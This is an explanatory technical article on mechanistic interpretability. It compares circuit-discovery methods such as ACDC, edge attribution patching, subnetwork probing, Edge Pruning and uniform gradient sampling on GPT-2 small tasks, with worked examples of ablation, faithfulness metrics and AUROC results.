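# Learned masks compared with ACDC and attribution patching for finding circuits in transformers

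## Circuits, ablation, and discovery by greedy search or attribution

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally. Much of it deals with circuits, which are small parts of a network's computation that each account for one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Researchers first found circuits by hand, switching off components and watching the output, and since 2023 they have automated much of that search. ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, removes connections one at a time and restores those whose removal changes the output noticeably. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each connection, for all connections at once. Mask-based methods give each connection a number between 0 and 1 and train all the numbers together, pushing most of them to 0. Comparing these methods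 first requires defining what counts as a connection and what it means to remove one.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token position, called the residual stream, through a series of layers. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Each of these components computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities for the next token.

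Components only add to the residual stream, so the input to any component is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. In the model's computation graph, the components are the nodes and each term of that sum is an edge. A head in layer 10 therefore has a direct edge from every head in layer 0.

Most of the experiments use GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one MLP. Each head takes three inputs from the residual stream, one each for its query, key and value. The query and key determine which positions the head draws on, and the value determines what it copies from them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ACDC, treats these inputs separately, and later work mostly does the same.

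The number of edges follows from this. If the layers are numbered from 0 to 11, the stream holds 1 + 13n outputs when layer n begins, one from the embedding and 13 from each earlier layer (twelve heads and an MLP). The layer's twelve heads have 36 inputs in total, and each input has an edge from every one of those outputs. The MLP also receives edges from the twelve heads in its own layer, so it has 13 + 13n incoming edges. The logits have 157 incoming edges, one from every output.

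- Edges into heads: 36 × (1 + 14 + 27 + … + 144) = 36 × 870 = 31,320
- Edges into MLPs: 13 + 26 + 39 + … + 156 = 1,014
- Edges into the logits: 157
- Total: 32,491

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) give the same total in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Conmy and colleagues have 32,923 in one of their graphs. Also counting the links from each head's query, key and value to its own output would account for the extra 432, since it adds three per head.

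### Two tasks and their altered inputs

Indirect object identification (IOI) is one of two tasks that recur throughout the comparisons. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They scored it by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour by hand to 26 of the model's 144 heads, including the Name Mover Heads, which copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

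The other task, Greater-Than, comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. The score is the total probability on valid two-digit years minus the total on invalid ones, so it runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 small scores about 0.82.

Both tasks come with altered inputs, which keep the sentence but remove the information the task depends on. For Greater-Than, the start year's last two digits become "01". A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 then raises the probability of all years after 01, including years that are wrong for the original sentence. IOI has several versions of the altered input. Wang and colleagues substitute three unrelated names, while Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov change only the second "John" to a third name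 such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the altered input largely defines the task. If it swaps one name for a random one, the circuit found is the one for preferring the right name over a random name.

### Ablation

Switching off part of a model, called ablation, always means replacing its output with something else, because later components still need a vector as input. The replacement can come from four places.

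If a Name Mover Head's output were a single number, it might be 9 on the Mary and John sentence, 5 on the altered sentence in which Sally does the giving, and 6 on average over the whole dataset. Zero ablation would replace the 9 with 0, mean ablation would replace it with 6, and counterfactual ablation would replace it with 5, the value from the paired altered input. Optimal ablation would use gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions across the dataset, perhaps 5.5, and replace the 9 with that.

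Zero is the crudest choice. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, and suggested that later components may rely on the average value as a fixed offset, so that a 0 breaks more than the thing under test. Conmy and colleagues preferred counterfactual ablation, on the argument that both zeros and averages can take the model away from activations it would ever really produce. (They also call the replacements corrupted activations. Some authors say resample ablation, though others reserve that name for values from a randomly chosen input.)

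Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm from false or inconsistent information in the replacement, which doesn't reflect the component's importance. They measured the combined damage for the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of the loss under mean ablation, and 89% of the loss under counterfactual ablation. So counterfactual ablation seems to cause fairly little spoofing here. However, it requires matched pairs for each task, which are easy to construct for sentences from a template but may be impossible to construct for looser behaviours.

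Ablating an edge is narrower than ablating a node. If the edge from u to v goes, only v receives the replacement, while every other component still gets u's actual output. Write z for the output of u on the current run, z′ for its output on the altered input, and i for a switch that is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. The input to v is then

sum over all u before v of [ i × z + (1 − i) × z′ ]

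Setting every switch to 1 gives the ordinary model run on the original sentence, and setting every switch to 0 gives the model run on the altered one. Mask-based methods use the same expression but let the switches take values between 0 and 1.

### Measuring a circuit

The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness: ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues define it as

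f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the task score, usually the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every edge ablated. Suppose that the full model has a logit difference of 3.6, the empty circuit has 0.1 and the circuit has 2.9. Then f = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

The ratio can go above 1. The IOI circuit includes heads that lower the correct name's logit, and a circuit that leaves them out may score higher than the full model. When Conmy and colleagues had their methods maximise the logit difference on IOI, they saw logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. Such a circuit performs the task but is a poor account of how the model does it.

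The common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full distribution over next tokens. For model probabilities p and circuit probabilities q, it is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens. It is 0 when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so a circuit can't score well by overshooting. It also detects changes that the logit difference misses. For example, if the model gives "Mary" 0.50, "John" 0.02 and everything else 0.48, while the circuit gives 0.25, 0.01 and 0.74, the ratio between the names is the same, so f is 1, but the KL divergence is about 0.15 (treating everything else as one outcome).

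Neither number shows whether the circuit has the right edges. For that one needs a reference circuit, either from earlier work by hand or from a model whose circuit is known by construction. Recovery then becomes a classification problem, with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as the usual score. Suppose that a graph has ten edges, four of which belong to the reference circuit, and that a method ranks them from most to least important as

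in, in, out, in, out, out, in, out, out, out

Keeping more and more edges from the top of the list gives these rates:

| Edges kept | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/4 | 0/6 |
| 3 | 2/4 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| 6 | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 7 | 4/4 | 3/6 |
| 10 | 4/4 | 6/6 |

Plotting the first rate against the second gives a stepped curve with an area of 0.83 under it. Counting pairs is a simpler way to get the same number. The ranking puts the true edge higher in 20 of the 24 possible pairs of one true edge and one false edge, and 20/24 = 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.5. ACDC produces a circuit but no ranking, so Conmy and colleagues ran it at many thresholds and drew the curve through the results.

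A high AUROC can be misleading in a real model. Conmy and colleagues' edge-level version of the hand-found IOI circuit has 1,041 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, so a false-positive rate of 1% still means about 300 wrong edges. The reference may also be wrong, since Conmy and colleagues expected the hand-found circuits to include superfluous edges and miss some important ones. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that two circuits can overlap with a reference about equally well but differ in faithfulness, so neither kind of score can substitute for the other.

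### ACDC: greedy search

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) treat circuit discovery as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the circuit below a given size whose output diverges least from the full model's. Trying every circuit is impossible because GPT-2 small's edges have 2^32,491 subsets.

ACDC makes one pass through the graph instead. It needs a set of original inputs, their altered partners and a threshold τ.

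1. Run the model on the altered inputs and store every activation. Run it on the original inputs and store the output probabilities.
2. Start with the full graph as the current circuit, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
3. Take the next node and one of its incoming edges. Ablate that edge, together with all the edges deleted so far, and compute the KL divergence from the full model.
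4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current circuit has a divergence of 0.10. Ablating one edge raises the divergence to 0.12. This rise of 0.02 is below τ, so ACDC removes the edge and 0.12 becomes the new baseline. Ablating the next edge raises the divergence to 0.20, and ACDC keeps that edge because the rise of 0.08 exceeds τ.

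With ACDC, the user picks a threshold rather than a circuit size, and has to try several values to get a circuit of, say, 500 edges. Small losses can add up, because each deletion is compared only with the circuit just before it. The result also depends on the order in which edges are tested, and Conmy and colleagues had to change the order of the heads to get good results on one of their tasks. The search needs one forward pass per edge, or over 32,000 for GPT-2 small. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B.

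### EAP and EAP-IG: attribution

EAP avoids the separate passes by assuming that the score responds to each edge in a straight line. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied to edges an approximation that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had put forward earlier that year. For an edge from u to v,

estimated change in m = (z′ − z) · (gradient of m with respect to v's input)

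The first factor is how far ablation would move u's output, and the second is how much the score changes per unit of movement. One forward pass on the altered input gives every z′, another on the original gives every z, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every component's input. After that, scoring each edge takes only a dot product. EAP ranks the edges by the absolute value of the estimate and keeps the top k, so the user can choose the circuit's size directly. Taking the absolute value keeps edges that work against the right answer as well as those that help.

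Attribution patching's estimates can be far from the true effects of ablating each edge. Syed and colleagues compared the two on a task about completing Python documentation in a small four-layer model and found an R² of only 0.27. The ranking of edges can still be useful when the sizes of the estimates are quite inaccurate, but it will miss an important edge whose gradient is zero, because the estimated effect of that edge is also zero.

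This happens wherever the score has levelled off. For example, a component's output z might raise the score one for one up to 1 and have no effect beyond that. If z is 3 on the original input and 0 on the altered input, ablation would lower the score by 1. But the curve is flat at 3, so the gradient and EAP's estimate are both 0. The KL divergence has this problem for every component. It is at its minimum, 0, when nothing is ablated, so all its gradients are 0 there, and EAP has to use a task score such as the logit difference.

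EAP-IG, from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, uses integrated gradients, which replaces the single gradient with an average over several points between the altered and the original input. They use five points. In the example, if z grows linearly from 0 to 3, the points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, which averages to 0.2, and 0.2 × (0 − 3) = −0.6. This is smaller in size than the true −1, but the edge no longer scores zero. With so few points, their placement affects the result. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a version of the formula that starts at the altered input and stops one step before the original, which gives −1.2 here.

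Averaging also makes the KL divergence usable, since its gradient is not zero at the intermediate points. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this is useful because evaluations often judge circuits by KL divergence, so the attribution then targets the same quantity that must stay low for a circuit to score well.

Mueller and colleagues distinguish two variants of EAP-IG. EAP-IG-inputs blends the token embeddings of the two sentences and runs the network on the result, so five steps take about five passes. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations inside the model one layer at a time, which multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers, to around sixty for GPT-2 small.

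### Edges that back each other up

EAP scores each edge as if it were the only one ablated, but testing a circuit means ablating tens of thousands together. This difference matters in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found Backup Name Mover Heads that do little on IOI until the regular Name Mover Heads are ablated, then take over their role. When a regular head is ablated alone, the backups mask part of the drop in performance.

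For example, suppose two edges, A and B, carry the values a and b, and the output is a + b, capped at 1. Both values are 1 on the original input and 0 on the altered one. The output drops from 1 to 0 only if both edges are removed.

| Method | Edge A | Edge B | Output of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation, one edge at a time | effect 0 | effect 0 | 0 (keeps neither) |
| EAP | score 0 | score 0 | 0 (keeps neither) |
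| ACDC, testing A first | deleted | kept | 1 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, five steps | score −0.4 | score −0.4 | 1 (keeps both) |

Exact measurement doesn't help, because removing either edge alone really has zero effect. Mueller and colleagues suggest this limitation as one reason why circuits built from exact single-edge effects aren't always the best on their benchmark. ACDC does better because it tests B with A already gone. EAP-IG-inputs avoids the problem because blending the inputs fades both edges together, passing through the region where the output still depends on them. If A and B came from different layers, EAP-IG-activations would fade one while the other stayed whole, and would score both at zero.

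Bhaskar and colleagues make interactions of this sort a main argument for optimising over all edges jointly. They use it against both older methods, though it is clearly stronger against EAP than against ACDC, which takes account of the edges it has already deleted but can't reconsider those deletions. A joint method evaluates whole combinations of edges. Suppose its objective gives a penalty of 1 for losing the output and 0.1 for each edge kept. The total penalty is then 1.0 for keeping neither edge, 0.2 for keeping both, and 0.1 for keeping one.

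Any penalty on size will therefore favour dropping the spare edge, so the best joint solution is faithful but contains only half of the mechanism. Conmy and colleagues saw this in a one-layer transformer they built around such a gate. A gradient-based score for heads found neither of the gate's two inputs. ACDC found one, as did subnetwork probing, the mask-based method in their comparison. Subnetwork probing also kept several nodes that had no part in the gate.

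## How subnetwork probing, Edge Pruning and uniform gradient sampling work

The two-edge example had only four combinations to compare, so finding the best one was easy. A real model has far too many, so mask-based methods search by gradient descent. They train only the switches and keep the model's weights fixed.

### The common recipe

1. Give every node or edge a mask value i between 0 and 1.
2. Run the model on the altered inputs and store the activations. Then run it on the original inputs, replacing each masked output z with the mixture i × z + (1 − i) × z′.
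3. Compute the loss, which is the KL divergence from the full model plus λ times the size of the mask.
4. Move all the mask values a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat from step 2 with new examples.
5. After some thousands of steps, round every mask value to 0 or 1.

The penalty λ is roughly the smallest increase in divergence that justifies keeping an edge. If λ is 0.01, an edge is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the divergence by more than 0.01, given the rest of the circuit. Li and Janson point out that ACDC's threshold τ sets the same trade-off, although τ tends to need a higher value than λ to reach the same circuit size.

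Mask learning is also closely related to EAP. The gradient of a score with respect to one mask value is (z − z′) times the gradient at the receiving component's input. When every mask value is 1, this equals EAP's estimate with the sign reversed. EAP in effect computes only the first gradient step, while a mask-based method recomputes the gradient thousands of times as other edges are gradually removed.

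Mask values that are trained directly can settle at fractions. In the two-edge example, setting both masks to 0.5 preserves the full output with a penalty of 0.1, which is exactly as good as keeping one edge and dropping the other. But rounding the masks then either keeps both edges or drops both and loses the output.

Drawing the mask values at random removes the incentive to use fractional values. If each edge is fully on half the time and fully off the other half, both are off in a quarter of the draws, and the average penalty is 0.25 for the lost output plus 0.1 for the edges, or 0.35. Always keeping one edge and dropping the other still has a penalty of 0.1, so this is now the optimum. But a random on/off draw has no gradient, and the three methods differ mainly in how they get around that.

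### Subnetwork probing

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) aimed to improve probing rather than to find circuits. Researchers often check whether a language model represents something like parts of speech by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations. But the probe may do well only because it learned the task itself. Cao and colleagues instead looked for a subset of the model's existing weights that could do the task with all the other weights set to zero, adding only a simple trained classification layer on top.

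Their masks follow the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) introduced in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*. Each mask has a trainable parameter θ. To get a mask value, the method draws a random number r, uniform between 0 and 1, and computes

s = sigmoid( (log(r / (1 − r)) + θ) / β )

i = min(1, max(0, 1.2 × s − 0.1))

Here sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and β is a constant called the temperature. The first line gives a number strictly between 0 and 1. The second stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1, so that a good share of the draws land exactly on 0 or 1. With θ = 1 and β = 2/3, three draws might go as follows:

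| r | s | Mask value i |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |

At these settings, about 7% of draws give 0, 35% give 1, and 58% fall in between. Raising θ to 3 changes the shares to 1%, 80% and 19%.

Because r doesn't depend on θ, the mask value for any given r is an ordinary function of θ, and gradient descent can use its slope. The slope is zero on clipped draws, so the divergence contributes a gradient to θ only on unclipped draws. The size penalty is the probability that a mask value isn't zero, sigmoid(θ + 2.4β), averaged over all masks, and computing it needs no sampling. Cao and colleagues held λ at zero for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily over the next half and then kept it constant.

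Conmy and colleagues made three changes to turn this into a circuit-finding method that they could compare with ACDC.

- They dropped the probe, since the model's own output already shows whether it performs the behaviour.
- They replaced the original loss, which rewarded correct labels, with the KL divergence from the full model (or the task score, when ACDC was using that). A circuit should reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes.
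- They applied the mask to activations instead of weights, so that a mask value of 0 could mean the activation from the altered input. In the original version, lowering a mask value scaled weights towards zero.

They also used a constant learning rate in place of the original schedule.

Their version, node SP, has one mask value per component, so it can't remove an edge without removing a node at one end of it. Suppose it keeps ten of GPT-2 small's heads, one in each of the first ten layers. Each of the 45 pairs of heads has three edges, into the later head's query, key and value. All 135 edges are then in the circuit, even if the behaviour uses only a dozen.

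Edge SP applies the same distribution to each edge separately. Li and Janson call their version HardConcrete Gradient Sampling (HCGS). Edge SP can express any circuit that ACDC can, but it needs about 32,000 trainable parameters for GPT-2 small, compared with 156 for one mask per head and MLP.

### Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, also puts a hard concrete mask on each edge. It differs mainly in how the model runs and how the user controls the circuit's size.

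In an ordinary transformer, all the heads in a layer read the same residual stream. With edge masks, each node needs its own input, because one head in layer 10 may receive the normal output of an early head while another head in that layer receives the altered version. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al.) therefore keeps a list of all earlier outputs instead of adding them into a single running sum, and computes a separate weighted sum of them for each node. This takes more memory than a node mask does.

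They found that edge masks alone had trouble reaching small circuits, and added a second set of masks for nodes. An edge's effective value is its own mask value times that of the node it comes from:

effective mask for the edge from u to v = (edge mask for u to v) × (node mask for u)

Lowering one node mask can therefore gradually remove hundreds of edges at once, but it cannot restore an edge that the edge mask has removed.

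Instead of a fixed price per edge, Edge Pruning has a target sparsity t, the fraction of edges to remove. If s is now the current sparsity, the loss is the KL divergence plus

λ1 × (t − s) + λ2 × (t − s)²

Gradient descent updates the masks to lower this loss, while gradient ascent updates λ1 and λ2 to raise it. If t is 0.95 and s is 0.90, the gap is 0.05, and λ1 and λ2 keep growing until the penalty is strong enough to remove the extra edges. If s overshoots t, λ1 starts to fall again. The user therefore doesn't have to guess which penalty weight will produce a circuit of the desired size.

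In the GPT-2 experiments, the target sparsity rises linearly from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, so the masks remove edges gradually. The runs usually end slightly below the target. To get very small circuits, Bhaskar and colleagues set targets as high as 1.1, which no circuit can reach, so training keeps pushing the masks to remove more edges.

At the end of training, Edge Pruning averages all the mask values and searches for a threshold that keeps that fraction of the masks. For example, masks of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.25 average 0.60, so three of the five are kept, and any threshold between 0.30 and 0.60 works. In the paper's experiments, the threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. A user who wants an exact number of edges can choose a different threshold.

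Li and Janson regard Edge Pruning as a form of HCGS, and in their tests its additional details didn't make it outperform their own simpler version. Other researchers have since varied the method. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses DiscoGP, whose straight-through estimator runs the model with masks rounded to 0 or 1 but ignores the rounding when calculating gradients. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) masks individual weights as well as edges, and adds a third loss term for completeness, meaning that the circuit should not leave out parts of the mechanism.

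### Uniform gradient sampling

Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) is Li and Janson's own method. It gives each edge a probability p of belonging to the best circuit, computed as the sigmoid of a trainable parameter θ. It also uses a quantity w = p(1 − p), which sets how often the edge is partly ablated. On each run of the model, the edge's mask value is

- a random number between 0 and 1, with probability w
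- exactly 1, with probability p − w/2
- exactly 0, with probability 1 − p − w/2

For p = 0.8, w is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The mask value is then 1 in 72% of runs, 0 in 12%, and a random fraction in 16%. The average is 0.72 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.8. It always equals p, because the random fractions average one half and replace equal numbers of 0s and 1s.

Updating p requires an estimate of how much the edge matters, given the edges currently likely to be in the circuit. This is the average difference in loss between having the edge on and having it off, with every other edge switched on or off at random according to its own probability. Li and Janson found that running many random circuits and comparing the average loss of those with the edge to those without it gives a poor estimate, since most of the variation comes from which other edges are on.

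Suppose the edge changes the loss by 0.01, and randomly sampling the other edges gives the loss a standard deviation of 0.5. With p = 0.8, it would take about 16,000 runs just to reduce the standard error of the comparison to 0.01, the size of the effect.

UGS uses a gradient instead. The total change in a smooth curve between 0 and 1 equals its average slope over that interval, so the slope of the loss at a uniformly random mask value equals, on average, the difference in loss between having the edge on and having it off. Each slope comes from a single run, so all the other edges are the same on both sides of the comparison. Their effect on the overall level of the loss cancels, leaving only their effect on this edge's contribution. If the loss in the example were a straight line in the mask value and the other edges didn't interact with this one, every slope would have a magnitude of 0.01,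 with no noise.

Mask values have to be spread over the whole range because a component's effect on the score can level off. The earlier component had an output of 3, and its effect levelled off at 1. The slope of the score with respect to its mask value is 3 below one third and 0 above it. The average slope over uniform draws is therefore 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the true effect, whereas EAP's estimate was 0.

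A separate run for each edge would be far too slow, so UGS measures the slopes of many edges in the same run. This introduces some error because each edge's slope is measured while some of the others are only partly on. Giving an edge fractional values more often provides more readings for that edge but adds error to the readings for the others. Li and Janson's choice of w balances these two effects. An undecided edge with p = 0.5 takes a fractional value in 25% of runs, and one with p = 0.99 in only 1%. In their usual batch of 60 runs (five inputs, each repeated twelve times), an edge with p = 0.8 averages about ten readings, and one with p = 0.99 averages fewer than one. An edge with p close to 1 needs fewer readings because changing θ hardly changes p, so noise in its gradient has little effect.

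Their derivation suggested sampling gradients more often for edges with noisier gradients, but this didn't improve the results. They suspect that such edges also disturb the others more when partly on.

The hard concrete distribution also produces slopes at fractional mask values. Li and Janson think this is why it works, more than the form of its size penalty. But its fractions aren't uniform, so the average slope is generally wrong even for a single edge. It can also leave many more edges partly on than UGS does. At θ = 1, where UGS starts all its edges, about 20% of them take fractional values on a given run, compared with 58% for hard concrete masks with the same θ and β = 2/3.

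For both UGS and HCGS, Li and Janson raise the penalty on edges attached to nodes that have few other edges in the circuit, which favours circuits with fewer nodes. They also switch off any edge in a sampled circuit that isn't connected to both the input and the output. Both methods can learn the constants for optimal ablation while training the masks. ACDC and EAP can't practically do this, because the best constants depend on the circuit and would have to be retrained for every candidate.

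### Single circuits and rankings

Comparing any of these methods with EAP raises a practical problem, because a run produces different things.

| Method | What the user sets | What one run gives |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | threshold τ | one circuit |
| Node SP, edge SP | penalty λ | one circuit, with a trained value for each node or edge |
| Edge Pruning | target sparsity | one circuit of about that size, with a trained value for each edge |
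| UGS | penalty λ | one circuit, with a probability for each edge |
| EAP, EAP-IG | nothing until the scores are ready | a ranking of all edges |

With a ranking, the user can keep the top 100 edges or the top 200, and the smaller circuit is always part of the larger one. Circuits from separate mask runs needn't be nested, because the best circuit of 100 edges may include a shortcut that the best circuit of 200 doesn't need.

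As with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues drew a curve for subnetwork probing from many runs, at 32 values of λ from 0.01 to 250. They joined the best points with what they call pessimistic segments, which assume no gain in true positives until the next measured circuit. Suppose one run gives a circuit with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a true-positive rate of 0.6, and another gives one with rates of 0.3 and 0.9. The area under the curve is 0.75 with pessimistic segments, but about 0.85 with straight lines. A method can therefore get a lower AUROC just because its settings left gaps between the measured circuits. Rankings avoid this problem because they can be cut at any point.

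The alternative is to turn a mask into a ranking by treating its trained values as scores. Mueller and colleagues score every edge for each method in MIB, UGS included, and evaluate circuits at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model. This needs less training than a separate mask for every size, but it asks for something the mask wasn't trained to provide. Li and Janson report that all but a handful of UGS's parameters end up strongly positive or strongly negative. That makes rounding easy, since the threshold hardly matters, but an edge at 0.998 isn't necessarily more important than one at 0.996. (HCGS leaves many parameters near zero even after 10,000 batches, although including or excluding those edges generally made little difference to performance.)

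Redundancy makes the ranking even less informative. In the two-edge example, a mask that drops the spare edge puts two equally important edges at opposite ends of the ranking. This counts as an error if the reference circuit includes both.

Attribution methods also have to convert their scores into a circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, treats scoring the components and selecting a subset as separate stages. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the usual choice is the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%. Mueller and colleagues either take the top edges directly or build the circuit by greedy search, and they can rank edges by absolute score, as EAP originally did, or by signed score. Masks don't allow this choice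 because their values run from 0 to 1 and don't show the direction of an edge's effect.

How edges are selected can matter even when the scoring method stays the same. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, got more faithful circuits by favouring edges whose scores stayed consistent across resampled data, and by replacing greedy selection with integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method. Some of the gap between two methods on a benchmark could therefore come from how the edges were selected.

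A node mask must also be converted into a set of edges. Conmy and colleagues count only the edges between the nodes that the mask keeps, which gives 135 edges for the ten heads in the earlier example. Mueller and colleagues count all of a node's outgoing edges, including those that lead to nodes outside the circuit, which gives 2,425 edges for the same ten heads, or about 7% of the model's edges.

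## Agreement with hand-found and Tracr-compiled circuits

The first comparisons of these methods counted the edges that each circuit shared with a reference circuit. Researchers found some of the reference circuits by tracing a behaviour by hand in a trained language model. Others came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so the circuit is known by construction. The main results date from 2023 and 2024. Other tests have since largely replaced these comparisons, but the results influenced which methods later papers compared.

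### The ACDC paper's five circuits

Conmy and colleagues used three language tasks and two programs compiled with Tracr. Two of the language tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, use GPT-2 small. In the third, Docstring, a four-layer model without MLPs predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The program xproportion outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input a, x, b, x gives 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. The other program, reverse, returns a list backwards.

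| Task | Model | Edges in the reference circuit |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 1,041 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 262 |
| Docstring | four layers, attention only | 37 |
| xproportion | two layers, compiled | 10 |
| reverse | three layers, compiled | 15 |

The edge counts for the language tasks depend partly on Conmy and colleagues' choices, because the hand analyses mostly described groups of heads. For IOI, they connected every head in one group to every head in another wherever the published diagram had an arrow between the groups, and added all the connections between those heads and the MLPs. In the Greater-Than analysis, all the earlier layers feed the queries of certain middle-layer heads. Those edges alone would have made up more than half of the circuit, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs, which they called a compromise.

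ACDC was compared with node SP and with the head importance score for pruning (HISP), which Michel, Levy and Neubig proposed in 2019 for shrinking models. HISP applies EAP's estimate to whole components instead of edges and keeps the k components with the largest scores.

They drew a curve for each method, varying k for HISP, and repeated this with counterfactual and zero ablation, and with the KL divergence and the task score as the objective. The Tracr models don't output probabilities, so there the objective was the distance between the model's output and the right answer. These are the resulting edge-level AUROCs:

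| Task | Objective | ACDC, counterfactual | HISP, counterfactual | Node SP, counterfactual | ACDC, zero | HISP, zero | Node SP, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.792 | 0.486 |
| Greater-Than | KL | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 | 0.701 | 0.693 | 0.163 |
| Docstring | KL | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 | 0.906 | 0.805 | 0.428 |
| IOI | task score | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.707 | 0.447 | 0.836 | 0.393 |
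| Greater-Than | task score | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.812 | 0.491 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| Docstring | task score | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.821 | 0.482 |
| xproportion | distance | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.829 |
| reverse | distance | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 | 1.000 | 0.577 | 0.801 |

With counterfactual ablation and the KL divergence, the combination that Conmy and colleagues preferred, ACDC leads on all three language tasks, beating node SP by about 0.05 on each. When the objective is the task score, ACDC drops to 0.461 on Greater-Than, where node SP gets 0.812, and comes last on IOI. Conmy and colleagues called the overall results mixed as to whether ACDC or SP is better, which seems right. They also say in the main text that ACDC has the best AUROC on reverse, but in the table HISP leads there by a wide margin.

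It is probably best not to rely much on HISP's exact figures. With the task score or distance as the objective, they are identical to three decimals under both kinds of ablation, even though the two versions of the formula use different replacement values. With the KL divergence as the objective, the formula as written should score every component zero, for the same reason that EAP can't use that objective.

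Several of the AUROCs are far below 0.5, which can result from a large gap in the curve rather than from ranking edges worse than chance. Suppose a method's runs recover at most 3 of the 15 edges in the reverse circuit, with no wrong edges, until one run keeps the whole graph. The pessimistic curve then stays at a true-positive rate of 3/15 until the false-positive rate reaches 1, so the area under it is 0.2.

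### What the edge count does to node SP

Node SP gets false positives even when its mask is perfect, because Conmy and colleagues count every edge between two kept components. If node SP kept exactly the 26 heads of the hand-found IOI circuit and all 12 MLPs, its circuit would have about 1,850 edges, compared with 1,041 in the reference. The roughly 800 extra edges would give a false-positive rate of about 2.5%. Each wrongly kept head in the middle of the network would add roughly 100 more.

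A rate of 2.5% barely affects the AUROC in a graph this large, but the effect is much greater in the small Tracr models. With zero ablation, node SP had a node-level AUROC of 1.000 on both programs, so some setting of λ kept exactly the right components, but its edge-level AUROCs were only 0.829 and 0.801. For xproportion, this means that keeping exactly the right nodes also kept at least 17% of the edges outside the circuit.

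Scoring nodes instead of edges removes this handicap, and Conmy and colleagues did that too. With counterfactual ablation:

| Task | Objective | ACDC, nodes | HISP, nodes | Node SP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL | 0.880 | 0.668 | 0.842 |
| Greater-Than | KL | 0.890 | 0.642 | 0.827 |
| Docstring | KL | 0.950 | 0.881 | 0.928 |
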